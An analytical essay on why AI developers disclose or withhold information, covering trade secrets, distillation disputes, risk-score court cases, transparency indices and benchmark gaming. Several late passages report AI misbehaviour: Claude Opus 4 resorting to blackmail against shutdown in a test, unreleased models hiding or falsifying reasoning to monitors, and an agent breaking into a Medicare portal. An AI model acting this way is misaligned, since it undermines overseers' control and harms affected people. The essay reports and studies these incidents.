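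In 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. The founder had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, it completed effectively none of them, and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. An investor who tried the app would have seen the order go through whether AI or a contractor placed it.

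These are accusations of lying, which Grossman's argument assumes does not happen, and laws against misleading investors existed long before AI. Opacity matters here because it delays discovery. A taxi company could not have made the same claim about its cars for long, because passengers would have checked for a driver. But the cases that reach the authorities are weak evidence of how common such claims are, or of how much more customers and investors paid because of them.

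In a well-known medical case, a model performed worse in a later test than its vendor had reported, though the case involved no accusation of fraud. Epic, a large US supplier of hospital record systems, offered a model that warned doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They measured how often it gave a higher risk score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who did not. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert setting they examined, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays.

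Epic and the researchers may have defined sepsis differently, and a model that works in one hospital can do worse in another, so the difference doesn't prove that Epic misreported anything. But it shows that trained professionals can use a product for a long time without knowing how good it is. A doctor who receives an alarm treats the patient and never learns what would have happened otherwise. The weakness became visible only when somebody collected the outcomes of tens of thousands of hospital stays. The case is weaker evidence about prices, because hospitals used the model as part of a larger record system, and nobody knows what they would have paid for it separately with a score of 0.63.

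### When opacity lowers the price

Developers with the worst products have the strongest incentive to remain opaque, while those with good products can lose a lot from opacity. If one chatbot is worth $90 to customers who understand it and another is worth $10, customers who can't tell them apart might pay $50 for either, the price of average quality. The developer of the better chatbot then loses $40 per sale, and the developer of the worse one gains $40. Cautious customers would pay less than $50 because of the risk, so the first developer would lose more and the second would gain slightly less.

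Repeat purchases reduce that gain. A customer who pays for a chatbot by the month can cancel after a few bad weeks. The households that bought Jayanne 4, by contrast, had to wait eight years for the result, and Célérier and Vallée suggest that such delays may explain why concern for reputation didn't restrain the banks. Long contracts and the trouble of moving data to another supplier put chatbot customers in a position closer to that of those households.

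Cheap trials help in the same way, but they reveal common faults much better than rare ones. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake once in every 2,000 answers, a customer who tests it on 200 questions has about a 90 percent chance of seeing none. The customer would need about 6,000 questions, and someone who can recognise the mistake, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A developer therefore has more to gain by hiding rare failures than by hiding everyday quality, which customers will discover anyway.

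Anyone with access to a model can test it on a public benchmark, a standard set of questions, and publish the score whether or not the developer wants it disclosed. Once the score is published, the developer can no longer profit by hiding it. But a benchmark helps only buyers whose work resembles its questions. A hospital cannot learn from mathematics and programming scores how often a model overlooks sepsis in the hospital's patients.

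Expert buyers can run their own tests and bargain over the results, which may be one reason developers that sell mainly to businesses tend to disclose more. They can also protect other buyers if a developer has to charge all customers the same price, because raising it would drive the experts away. The mortgage investors had the experts and the documents, but the securities carried top ratings and house prices were rising, so a close reading must have seemed a waste of money. A large company choosing between two well-known chatbots may also decide that close scrutiny isn't worth the money, especially if its competitors have already bought one of them.

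## How secrecy protects developers from rivals and from courts

Secrecy can hinder both rival developers and lawyers with injured clients. A rival wants to build an equally good model for less money, and a lawyer wants to find out what the developer knew about the model's faults. Both have much more to gain from close scrutiny than a company that buys a chatbot, which may not think it worth paying for. Trade-secret law helps developers maintain their secrecy.

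### Trade secrets and patents

EU law sets three conditions for a trade secret, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about credit scoring. The information must not be generally known or easily accessible to people in the business, it must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. American law is similar. The owner doesn't have to register the secret, and protection lasts as long as the information stays secret.

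A developer's training data can be secret even if every web page in it is public, because rivals don't know which pages the developer chose, which it threw out, or how often it repeated the best ones.

To get a patent, an inventor must publish a description that other specialists can follow, and in return can stop others from using the invention for about 20 years. Suppose a developer finds that a model programs better if it sees mathematics texts last. If the developer applies for a patent, rivals can usually read the description within 18 months. To enforce the patent, the developer would have to prove that a rival had used the method inside a private data centre. Patents are even less suited to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or to its training text, because patent offices don't normally grant patents on lists of numbers or collections of text.

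However, trade secrets are easier to lose than patents. The law forbids theft and breach of confidence, but it lets a rival discover the same method through its own research or, if no contract forbids it, by studying a product it obtained lawfully. Protection ends once the information becomes generally known, so a developer that posts its weights online can't make them secret again. An engineer who explains a method at a conference may forfeit protection for it. A developer may therefore withhold some facts out of general legal caution rather than because it believes those particular facts are valuable.

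### What OpenAI stopped publishing

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the model's results on many exams, including the bar exam and a sommelier test, but very little about how OpenAI made the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the standard design for language models, that its training data included public and licensed material, and that human feedback had shaped its answers. It withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing, the make-up of the data and the training method. One graph shows how well OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from smaller models, but it gives computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see that the prediction was good without learning how much computing OpenAI used.

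OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4" as its reasons for withholding details, without saying which reason applied to which item. It also planned to share more details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that users would see only a summary of this text, citing user experience, competitive advantage and the chance to monitor the model. OpenAI hoped to read the chain of thought for signs that, for example, the model was manipulating a user. Training the model to keep its reasoning acceptable might teach it to leave such signs out, so OpenAI decided against it. The reasoning might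 then contain unacceptable text, which OpenAI didn't want users to see.

The risk of showing readers something unpleasant is a sensible reason to hide some passages from the general public, but a weaker reason to hide all of the raw text from a software company that would accept that risk. OpenAI did not explain what it meant by competitive advantage. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took it to mean stopping others from training their models on the reasoning. As someone who builds software on such models, he was unhappy with the decision. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, from Asimov's Addendum, programmers who used o1 in their own software paid for all of the reasoning text but did not receive even the summary.

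### Training a model on a rival's answers

Willison was describing distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can also open accounts, send a developer's model many questions and train its own model to give similar answers. The rival's model then acquires some of the same abilities, even though the rival never sees the weights or the training data.

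Visible reasoning makes it easier for a rival to train its model on a better model's outputs. Suppose the rival's model can't solve a certain kind of geometry problem. If the better model replies only "42", the rival's model learns the answer to one problem and little about how to solve the next. If the better model also shows 800 words of working, the rival's model can train on every step and learn how to notice a mistake and try something else.

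American developers have increasingly accused Chinese companies of copying them in this way. OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google reported more than 100,000 prompts meant to reveal the reasoning of its Gemini model, according to TechInformed.

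In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. In September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI also named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory that month, and concluded that distillation had let the companies develop models much more quickly and cheaply.

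Chen and Zhang (2026) replied in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times with *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says distillation is common across the industry and the accusations are meant to hold China back. Anthropic agrees that distillation is common, but objects to the false accounts and the lack of permission. Fortune (2026) also asks where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. OpenAI itself trained GPT-4 partly on text from the internet, and most of the people who wrote that text had no say in it.

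The figures in these accusations come mostly from the developers' own records, which outsiders can't inspect. The agencies' advisory supports them, though US agencies are hardly neutral in a contest with China. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copying improved the rivals' models. But Anthropic says that in its own experiments, distillation brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies collected, so the copying probably did help them.

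Anthropic's customers now get a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the raw text. This slows copying by rivals but doesn't prevent it. One lab sent more than 12,000 test requests to find out how to extract the reasoning, and although most failed, some succeeded. Hiding the reasoning also deprives honest customers of the full text.

### When safety and profit recommend the same silence

Developers have a serious case for secrecy. Anthropic warns that a model made by illicit distillation is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as refusing to help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. It also reports that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in these fields even when the copied exchanges contain little about them.

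Secrecy can also help developers recover what they spend on research. In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $1 billion on a model and has to charge each customer $30 a month to recover the money. If a rival can copy most of the model's abilities for $50 million, it can charge $10 and still make a profit. Developers who expect this will spend less on research. Patents exist for a similar reason, but they make the method public, whereas secrecy forces other researchers to repeat the same experiments.

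Critics reply that developers would keep the same information secret whether they were acting for the public or for profit. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, argues that commercial arguments and warnings about misuse together make secrecy look both rational and ethical, while in practice it serves as a competitive asset. The report on GPT-4, for example, could have come from a company that cared only about safety or from one that cared only about its lead.

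A developer's safety and commercial motives for secrecy are easier to tell apart when only one of them applies. A prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards would be useful to criminals but has little commercial value, so a developer that withholds it probably does so for safety. The rate at which a chatbot invents court cases is of little use to criminals or to a rival's engineers, so neither safety nor competition justifies keeping it secret. Both motives could explain most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. For example, knowing which hardware OpenAI used could save a rival money, but could also help someone build a powerful model without safeguards.

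Competition and cybersecurity are much weaker reasons to withhold details from an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the auditor doesn't build competing models or plan cyberattacks. The details could still leak, but a developer that refuses even this kind of access needs to explain why the precautions would not be enough.

Hiding a model's reasoning also hurts safety, because only the developer can monitor the full text. If OpenAI is right that a chain of thought can reveal manipulation, outside researchers with access to it could look for manipulation too. Access would help them less if the text omits much of the model's actual computation or becomes hard even for developers to read.

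### A secret formula in a criminal court

Courts dealt with secret software before chatbots were common. Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received scores from COMPAS, a program that uses a person's criminal file and an interview to estimate how likely similar people are to offend again. Loomis scored high on all three risk scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record. He was sentenced to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

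Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, treated the formula for its risk scores as a trade secret and didn't disclose how it weighed the answers. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that this violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information, because he couldn't check his score. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his argument. It said he could check the 21 answers about his past on which the score was partly based, such as his 12 earlier arrests, and could offer other evidence that the score was wrong. It also said that he and the sentencing judge had seen the same report.

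A defendant who can see the inputs to his risk score but not how they are weighted can't tell whether the score is right. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the sentencing court did not even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or from another state. Withholding the same information from the judge and the defendant treats them equally, but it doesn't make the score more accurate.

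The Wisconsin judges did limit how courts may use COMPAS. A court may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Reports that include a score must carry warnings for the sentencing judge that the company has kept its method secret and that some studies suggest the program may rate too many minority offenders as high-risk. A judge who reads these warnings has reason to be careful but still doesn't know how much to discount the score.

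Secrecy may not have changed Loomis's sentence, since the trial judge said it would have been the same without COMPAS. Secrecy also didn't prevent outsiders from testing the program. The news organisation ProPublica didn't know the formula, but it could compare the scores of about 10,000 defendants in Florida with what they later did. It found that black defendants were far more likely than white defendants to be wrongly rated as higher-risk. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

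Defendants have also asked to see the source code of forensic software. Courts in New York, Ohio, Pennsylvania and Washington refused on trade-secret grounds, according to ABA Journal's *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice*, which cites the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler for these cases. Wexler argued in the Stanford Law Review in 2018 that criminal courts should not recognise a trade-secret privilege, a right to withhold evidence because it is commercially valuable. In Wexler's view, the privilege lacks a sound historical basis, harms defendants, and protects companies more than ordinary trade-secret law does. That law mainly stops rivals from taking a business's secrets, whereas defendants want the code to defend themselves. A judge can let a defence expert read the code and punish the expert for leaking it.

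Judges could make this change themselves, because in most states the privilege comes from earlier court decisions, as Samuelson (2017) points out in *Questioning Trade Secret Privileges in Criminal Cases*, a review of Wexler's article. Ram (2018), in *Innovating Criminal Justice*, argues that good criminal-justice tools do not depend on trade secrecy, though companies might respond that they won't develop such tools if they have to reveal the code. A police force could, for instance, pay more for a program that defence experts may inspect.

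Some courts have ordered access to secret software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court told prosecutors to let a defence expert examine the source code of a DNA-analysis program under a confidentiality order. An AI developer could object that its weights are worth far more than such a program and that no court can undo a leak. But someone harmed by a chatbot would seldom need the weights, which explain nothing on their own. The developer's test results and a chance to put new questions to the same version of the model would be more useful.

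### The European rule on secret scores

The case before the EU's highest court began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had used an automated method to assess her and rated her too great a risk. But the information it gave her about the assessment suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet refused to say more, citing a trade secret.

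In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person in this position has a right to an explanation of how the company actually used her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and understandable even if the method is complex, so the company can't satisfy the rule by handing over a complicated formula.

The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how much different personal data would have changed the result. A company can find this out even for a model it doesn't understand by changing one fact, such as an address, and running the model again. But the answer can mislead if the effect of one fact depends on others. For example, moving to another district might raise a young applicant's score but lower an older applicant's.

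In the EU, a company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. No EU country may set a blanket rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure. The judges in Loomis's case never saw how COMPAS calculated its scores, whereas an Austrian judge can examine Dun & Bradstreet's method before deciding whether secrecy is justified, and may still side with the company.

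Companies also argue that people will manipulate a scoring system if they know how it works. Cofone replies that this is a danger only if people can change the relevant facts easily and without improving at what the system is meant to measure. Someone who raises a credit score by paying bills on time for years, for example, has also become a safer borrower.

The ruling covers decisions that software alone makes about a person and that have legal or similarly serious effects. It gives no comparable right to somebody who received bad advice from a chatbot. It also came late for CK, who was still trying to enforce a 2019 Austrian court decision in her favour more than five years later. A company that eventually has to explain itself may still benefit from the delay, especially if most people give up sooner.

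### Whether a black box can take the blame

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that companies benefit when people confuse what nobody can know about AI with what companies have decided not to reveal. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails revealing that an engineer planned to shut it down, and implying that he was cheating on his spouse. The set-up left it a choice between blackmail and accepting the shutdown, and 84 percent of its responses involved blackmail. News coverage linked this result to the mysterious workings of a "black box", but Salvaggio thinks the testers' choices explain much of the result. Salvaggio also counts a company's instructions to its model, its training data and its safety measures as design decisions that the company could disclose.

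The sociologist Alondra Nelson made a similar argument at a 2026 conference, according to *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*. Nelson's examples of what companies know but withhold include unpublished research and the findings of people who attack a model to expose its faults. Nelson also believes that companies blur the line intentionally, though their intent is harder to establish than the blurring.

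Opacity could protect a company in court because a person suing for negligence has to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. If everyone believes that no one can discover why the AI acted as it did, an injured person may not know whom to accuse or what to accuse them of.

This belief can overlook the decisions people make about how to use an algorithm. UnitedHealth described nH Predict, which predicts how long patients will need care, as a "care-support tool". But Cofone cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which found that managers set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the tool's predictions, or about five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. A judge can decide whether that target was reasonable without knowing anything about the algorithm.

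The documents that the Minnesota court ordered UnitedHealth to produce were also mostly about people. They included policies, training materials, staff performance records and the workings of the company's AI review board. The court did not order UnitedHealth to publish its source code. Cofone's account is good evidence that an opaque tool can conceal human decisions, but weaker evidence that the company tried to blame the tool, because it mainly describes resistance to disclosure.

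Salvaggio accepts that researchers have real trouble explaining how a network reaches its outputs, but writes that "we know how LLMs work" because we know that they associate words. Knowing this in general doesn't explain why Claude used blackmail in 84 percent of cases rather than 20 percent, or predict what it would do in a real office. A developer can truthfully say that it chose the training data but doesn't know why the model gave a particular answer.

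Even a developer that really doesn't know why its model failed may still be liable. American and European product liability law can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. If a bottle of lemonade explodes in a customer's hand, for example, the customer can often recover damages without explaining why the glass failed. A 2024 EU directive extends this to software. It lets a court presume a defect if a company fails to produce relevant evidence, or if a claim is likely to be true but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. A developer that can't explain its model may find it harder to defend itself under this rule.

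Secrecy can protect a developer under product liability law. In many American states, people who say a product's design was dangerous have to show that the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer one. Those harmed by a chatbot might have to argue that different training data or more testing would have prevented the harm. They would need the developer's training and test records, which the developer may claim are trade secrets.

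## Why developers disclose some capabilities and risks and withhold others

A developer may voluntarily publish some test results when it releases a model, yet argue in court that its other test records are trade secrets. Customers can usually find out how well a new chatbot does mathematics, but they learn less often how it did on tests for dangerous abilities, and hardly ever what text the developer trained it on.

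### What thirteen companies made public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures about their main models using 100 yes-or-no questions. One question was whether the company had published how much computing power it used for training. Each satisfactory answer earned a point. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89 percent of the time. The companies could dispute their scores before publication.

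The average score in the index was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, followed by Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), two smaller companies that sell to businesses. The best-known developers, Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35), were in the middle. xAI and the image company Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Much of the 17-point drop in the average score, from 58 in 2024, comes from changes in the index, though Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents it as a general decline. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, altered 36 and kept only 9. They made several questions harder, so that a vague description of a model's abilities no longer earned a point, and added four companies, all of which scored poorly. The nine companies in both editions lost about 6 points on average, and the harder questions may explain part of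 that.

Some companies became less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so the scores describe companies' conduct in 2025.

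*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), a narrower audit, checked whether Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish five kinds of information that would help others judge how well a model's written reasoning can reveal misbehaviour. No company covered all five, but for each kind, at least one company had published something. A company would struggle to argue that it can't disclose information that a direct rival already publishes.

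### Whether incentives explain the scores

Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to make companies more open about several topics, including training data and computing power. Copyright lawsuits discourage developers from listing the texts they used, and developers may see their computing power as an advantage over rivals. But the researchers also conclude that companies' scores mainly reflect how much each one cares about transparency. IBM earned all 34 points for questions about how it built its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. If industry-wide pressure determined the scores, they should be closer together.

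But companies in the same industry can face different pressures. IBM disclosed that its model had cost about $10 million, far less than the largest models, so the leading developers probably had little to learn from its methods. IBM also advertises "enterprise-grade trust" to business customers. It therefore risked little by publishing its methods and may have gained sales, whereas OpenAI could lose much more by publishing its own. In the index, the developers thought to use the most computing power were also the least open about it. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that it kept the information private to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property.

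The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that sell to both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that sell mainly to consumers averaged 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that a company building a product on someone else's model wants to know more about it than an ordinary user does because the company takes on the model's risks.

However, all four business-focused companies wrote their own reports, which could include unpublished information, while the researchers had to search public documents for six of the other nine. Among companies that wrote their own reports, the business-focused group still scored much higher, at 68 points against 36. But Amazon, which is in that group, scored only 39, slightly less than Google. The other three business-focused companies, which scored high, aren't competing to build the most powerful models. They may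 have scored high because their customers demand openness or because they have fewer valuable secrets, but four companies are too few to tell which matters more. One company that declined to take part argued that this kind of transparency is inappropriate for a business that sells to other businesses.

The scoring rules may also have helped the business-focused companies, because a developer could earn a point by explaining that another company held the information. IBM and Writer, whose models run inside their customers' own systems, disclosed that they knew little about how customers used the models, and both scored very well on the questions about usage.

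Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index. Wan and colleagues suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but gain little from a high one. This would explain why a public ranking leads the worst performers to improve but doesn't make the largest companies candid.

### Why good news gets published first

The index found that companies were more willing to name a risk than to publish their model's test results. The table shows how many of the 13 companies disclosed each item.

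| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The safeguards it added during training | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Results showing how well the safeguards work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues argue that incentives explain why companies disclose capability results more readily than risk results. High scores help a company sell its model, while risk results could help people sue. Suppose a developer reports that its chatbot gave dangerous medical advice in 3 percent of test conversations. A patient harmed by the chatbot could use that figure to argue that the developer knew about the danger. A list of risks that includes "medical advice" would help the patient's case much less. By contrast, all 13 companies published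 their terms of use, which can help a developer defend itself in court.

These figures fit the explanation but don't prove it. Capability tests are often cheaper, because anyone can give a model a public set of mathematics problems, whereas testing whether it could help make a biological weapon requires specialists and secure facilities. Publishing some details of such tests might also help criminals. The four companies that published risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. Google and Meta did not, though they have as much reason to worry about lawsuits as OpenAI does, so liability can't be the whole explanation. A law that stopped plaintiffs from using voluntarily published risk results would be a better test of whether liability matters. If companies then published many more of these results, fear of lawsuits had probably been holding them back.

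### How true scores can mislead

A developer can also give a false impression of its model by publishing only accurate figures. One way is to run a test many times and publish the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores predicts how often the higher-scoring model will win:

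chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

On Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes, a model rated 100 points above another should beat it 64 percent of the time. "The Leaderboard Illusion" found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site and that only the results of released models became public. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

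Luck makes the best of many scores misleading. Suppose a developer submits identical copies of one model, and the limited number of votes makes their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the best of two copies will score about 6 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other companies' models or versions ranked between them.

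LMArena, which runs the site, disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It says that the margins of error of those two scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. It estimates that even the best of 50 versions would gain only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. It also says that its testing policy has been public since March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that choosing the best version helps a developer release a better product.

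The overlap doesn't refute the criticism, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will publish the higher one, even if the difference is luck. But LMArena is right that the effect on quality is small. By the formula above, an 11-point advantage means winning 51.6 percent of contests instead of 50. It matters mainly because the models are so close together that a few points can move one up several places, and a company can advertise its rank. The simulation by Singh and colleagues is less convincing, because their paper reports a benefit of 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both sides also have an interest in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and LMArena's business depends on people trusting its rankings.

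Selective reporting is more misleading when customers can't use the version that earned the score. Meta announced Llama 4 with a high Chatbot Arena score, and disclosed in small print that the score came from an experimental version tuned for conversation. It did not release that version. Yann LeCun, who was leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was on bad terms with the company by then, but his account fits what Meta had disclosed.

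A second problem arises when a model has seen the test questions during training. If a model can solve 60 percent of new problems but has memorised the answers to 100 of the 500 questions in a test, it will score 68 percent. Outsiders can't correct the score without knowing what was in the training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, found that the developers of only 9 of 30 models had published statistics on this overlap or released the data so that others could measure it. The 2025 index, which used its own standard and a different set of models, found none among 13.

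OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warned that a widely used programming test had become "increasingly contaminated". OpenAI had introduced the test in 2024, and developers had regularly reported their scores on it. The company recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks in that test were broken too. This candour was useful and probably did OpenAI little harm, since the warning lowered the value of its rivals' scores as much as its own.

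Developers can also raise a score by letting a model work longer. Bengio and colleagues report that extra computing power during a task has led to especially large gains in mathematics, programming and science. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model on a set of visual puzzles. It scored 75.7 percent with a limited amount of computing power and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much. The foundation published both scores, but a customer who saw only the higher one might buy the model and get the lower performance, because few companies would pay 170 times as much for each answer. Of the developers assessed in the index, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much time and computing power their models needed for a specified task.

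Headline scores are much easier to compare than notes on how developers obtained them. This limits unravelling, which in theory should solve these problems because buyers would assume the worst about any score that came without such details.

### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

A developer that needs billions of dollars before its next model earns anything has to persuade investors that the model will be powerful. It also competes for researchers, many of whom want to work with the best models. Some critics think that even warnings about AI help attract investors and researchers, since calling a product dangerous implies that it is impressive. Others think companies issue the warnings to bring about rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

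The dispute goes back at least to February 2019, when OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 and withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. The company released the full version that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 looks harmless today, which supports the critics, but a cautious company will sometimes hold back a product that turns out to be safe, and OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment.

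In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they didn't want to compete with free, open models. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped invent the methods behind today's AI, replied that he had left Google so he could speak freely about the danger. Because he gave up a job to express the fear, his reply is good evidence against the claim that it is only a corporate invention, but it is weaker evidence about the motives of executives who warn of the same danger and keep selling the product.

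David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using "fear-mongering" to obtain favourable regulation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported a California law whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, because they were among its most important customers. This is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden small companies, but it doesn't address the claim that its warnings attract customers and investors.

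Whether a warning is good advertising depends partly on what it is about. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a large jump in the hacking abilities of its Mythos model before releasing it. That was a serious warning, but a bank that wants to find weaknesses in its own software could also read it as a recommendation. A warning that a model cheats on tests or deceives the people who monitor it would appeal to the bank much less. Developers have published both kinds of warning, although they should prefer the first and avoid the second if fear were mainly a sales technique.

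Tully and colleagues found that people who knew less about AI tended both to fear it more and to want it more, but they didn't test whether frightening people increases their demand for it. Researchers could test this by showing investors or customers the same model with and without a warning from its developer, then asking what they would pay. Until someone does this, the idea that fear increases demand for AI remains plausible but unproven. Even if it does, Amodei could sincerely believe his warnings.

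### Reasons to keep abilities quiet

Developers also have incentives to make their models sound weaker, or at least not to mention the strongest ones. Charnock and colleagues examine what developers might lose by revealing how they use models inside the company, for instance to write code or generate training data for the next model. A rival could learn about a new model long before its release. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. And if it admitted that its models work for hours without human supervision, it might attract attention from regulators and journalists.

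Charnock and colleagues propose that companies publish summaries and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They admit that this can't remove every risk to a company's reputation, because the details may alarm a regulator. But they argue that companies benefit from finding dangerous practices early. Their account of what worries developers is reasonable, but it isn't evidence of what any company has decided or why.

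A developer's own safety promises can also give it a reason not to find out what its model can do. Seven of the 13 companies in the index publish thresholds at which they would consider a risk unacceptable or add further tests. Suppose a company has promised to delay any model that could give a beginner substantial help in making a weapon. If it tests for two days and finds nothing, it can release the model on time and has no damaging result to hide. If it tests for another two weeks, it might discover the ability and lose months of sales.

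*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of November 24, cites more than two dozen sources on the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released. They said these models are far more powerful than the public ones and that the companies have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced reportedly hid their reasoning or falsified it to satisfy the people monitoring them. According to the report, many employees no longer believed the companies could release such models safely, and staff were debating whether to reserve future ones for internal use or stop training them.

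The companies had let the public see some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to prove hundreds of other results. The public could see that the companies had much stronger models, but it learned about many of the difficulties in controlling them from anonymous employees. In the index, too, companies published more about abilities than about risks.

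Anonymous sources are hard to assess. People frightened by their work may be more likely than others to call a reporter, and a story about models too powerful to release could also impress investors. But the number of sources makes it unlikely that the story came from one unhappy team. In the replies Mills reports, the companies also didn't deny the main points. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. As an example, the spokesperson said Anthropic had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security.

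Some of the sources feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Keeping a model internal could be both cautious and profitable, since the company could use it for research without letting rivals copy its answers, but the company would give up the income from selling it. Outsiders can't tell whether caution or profit matters more, as with the details that OpenAI withheld about GPT-4.

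### What candour costs and earns

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its AI agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Most happened in May or June. In one June case, an agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

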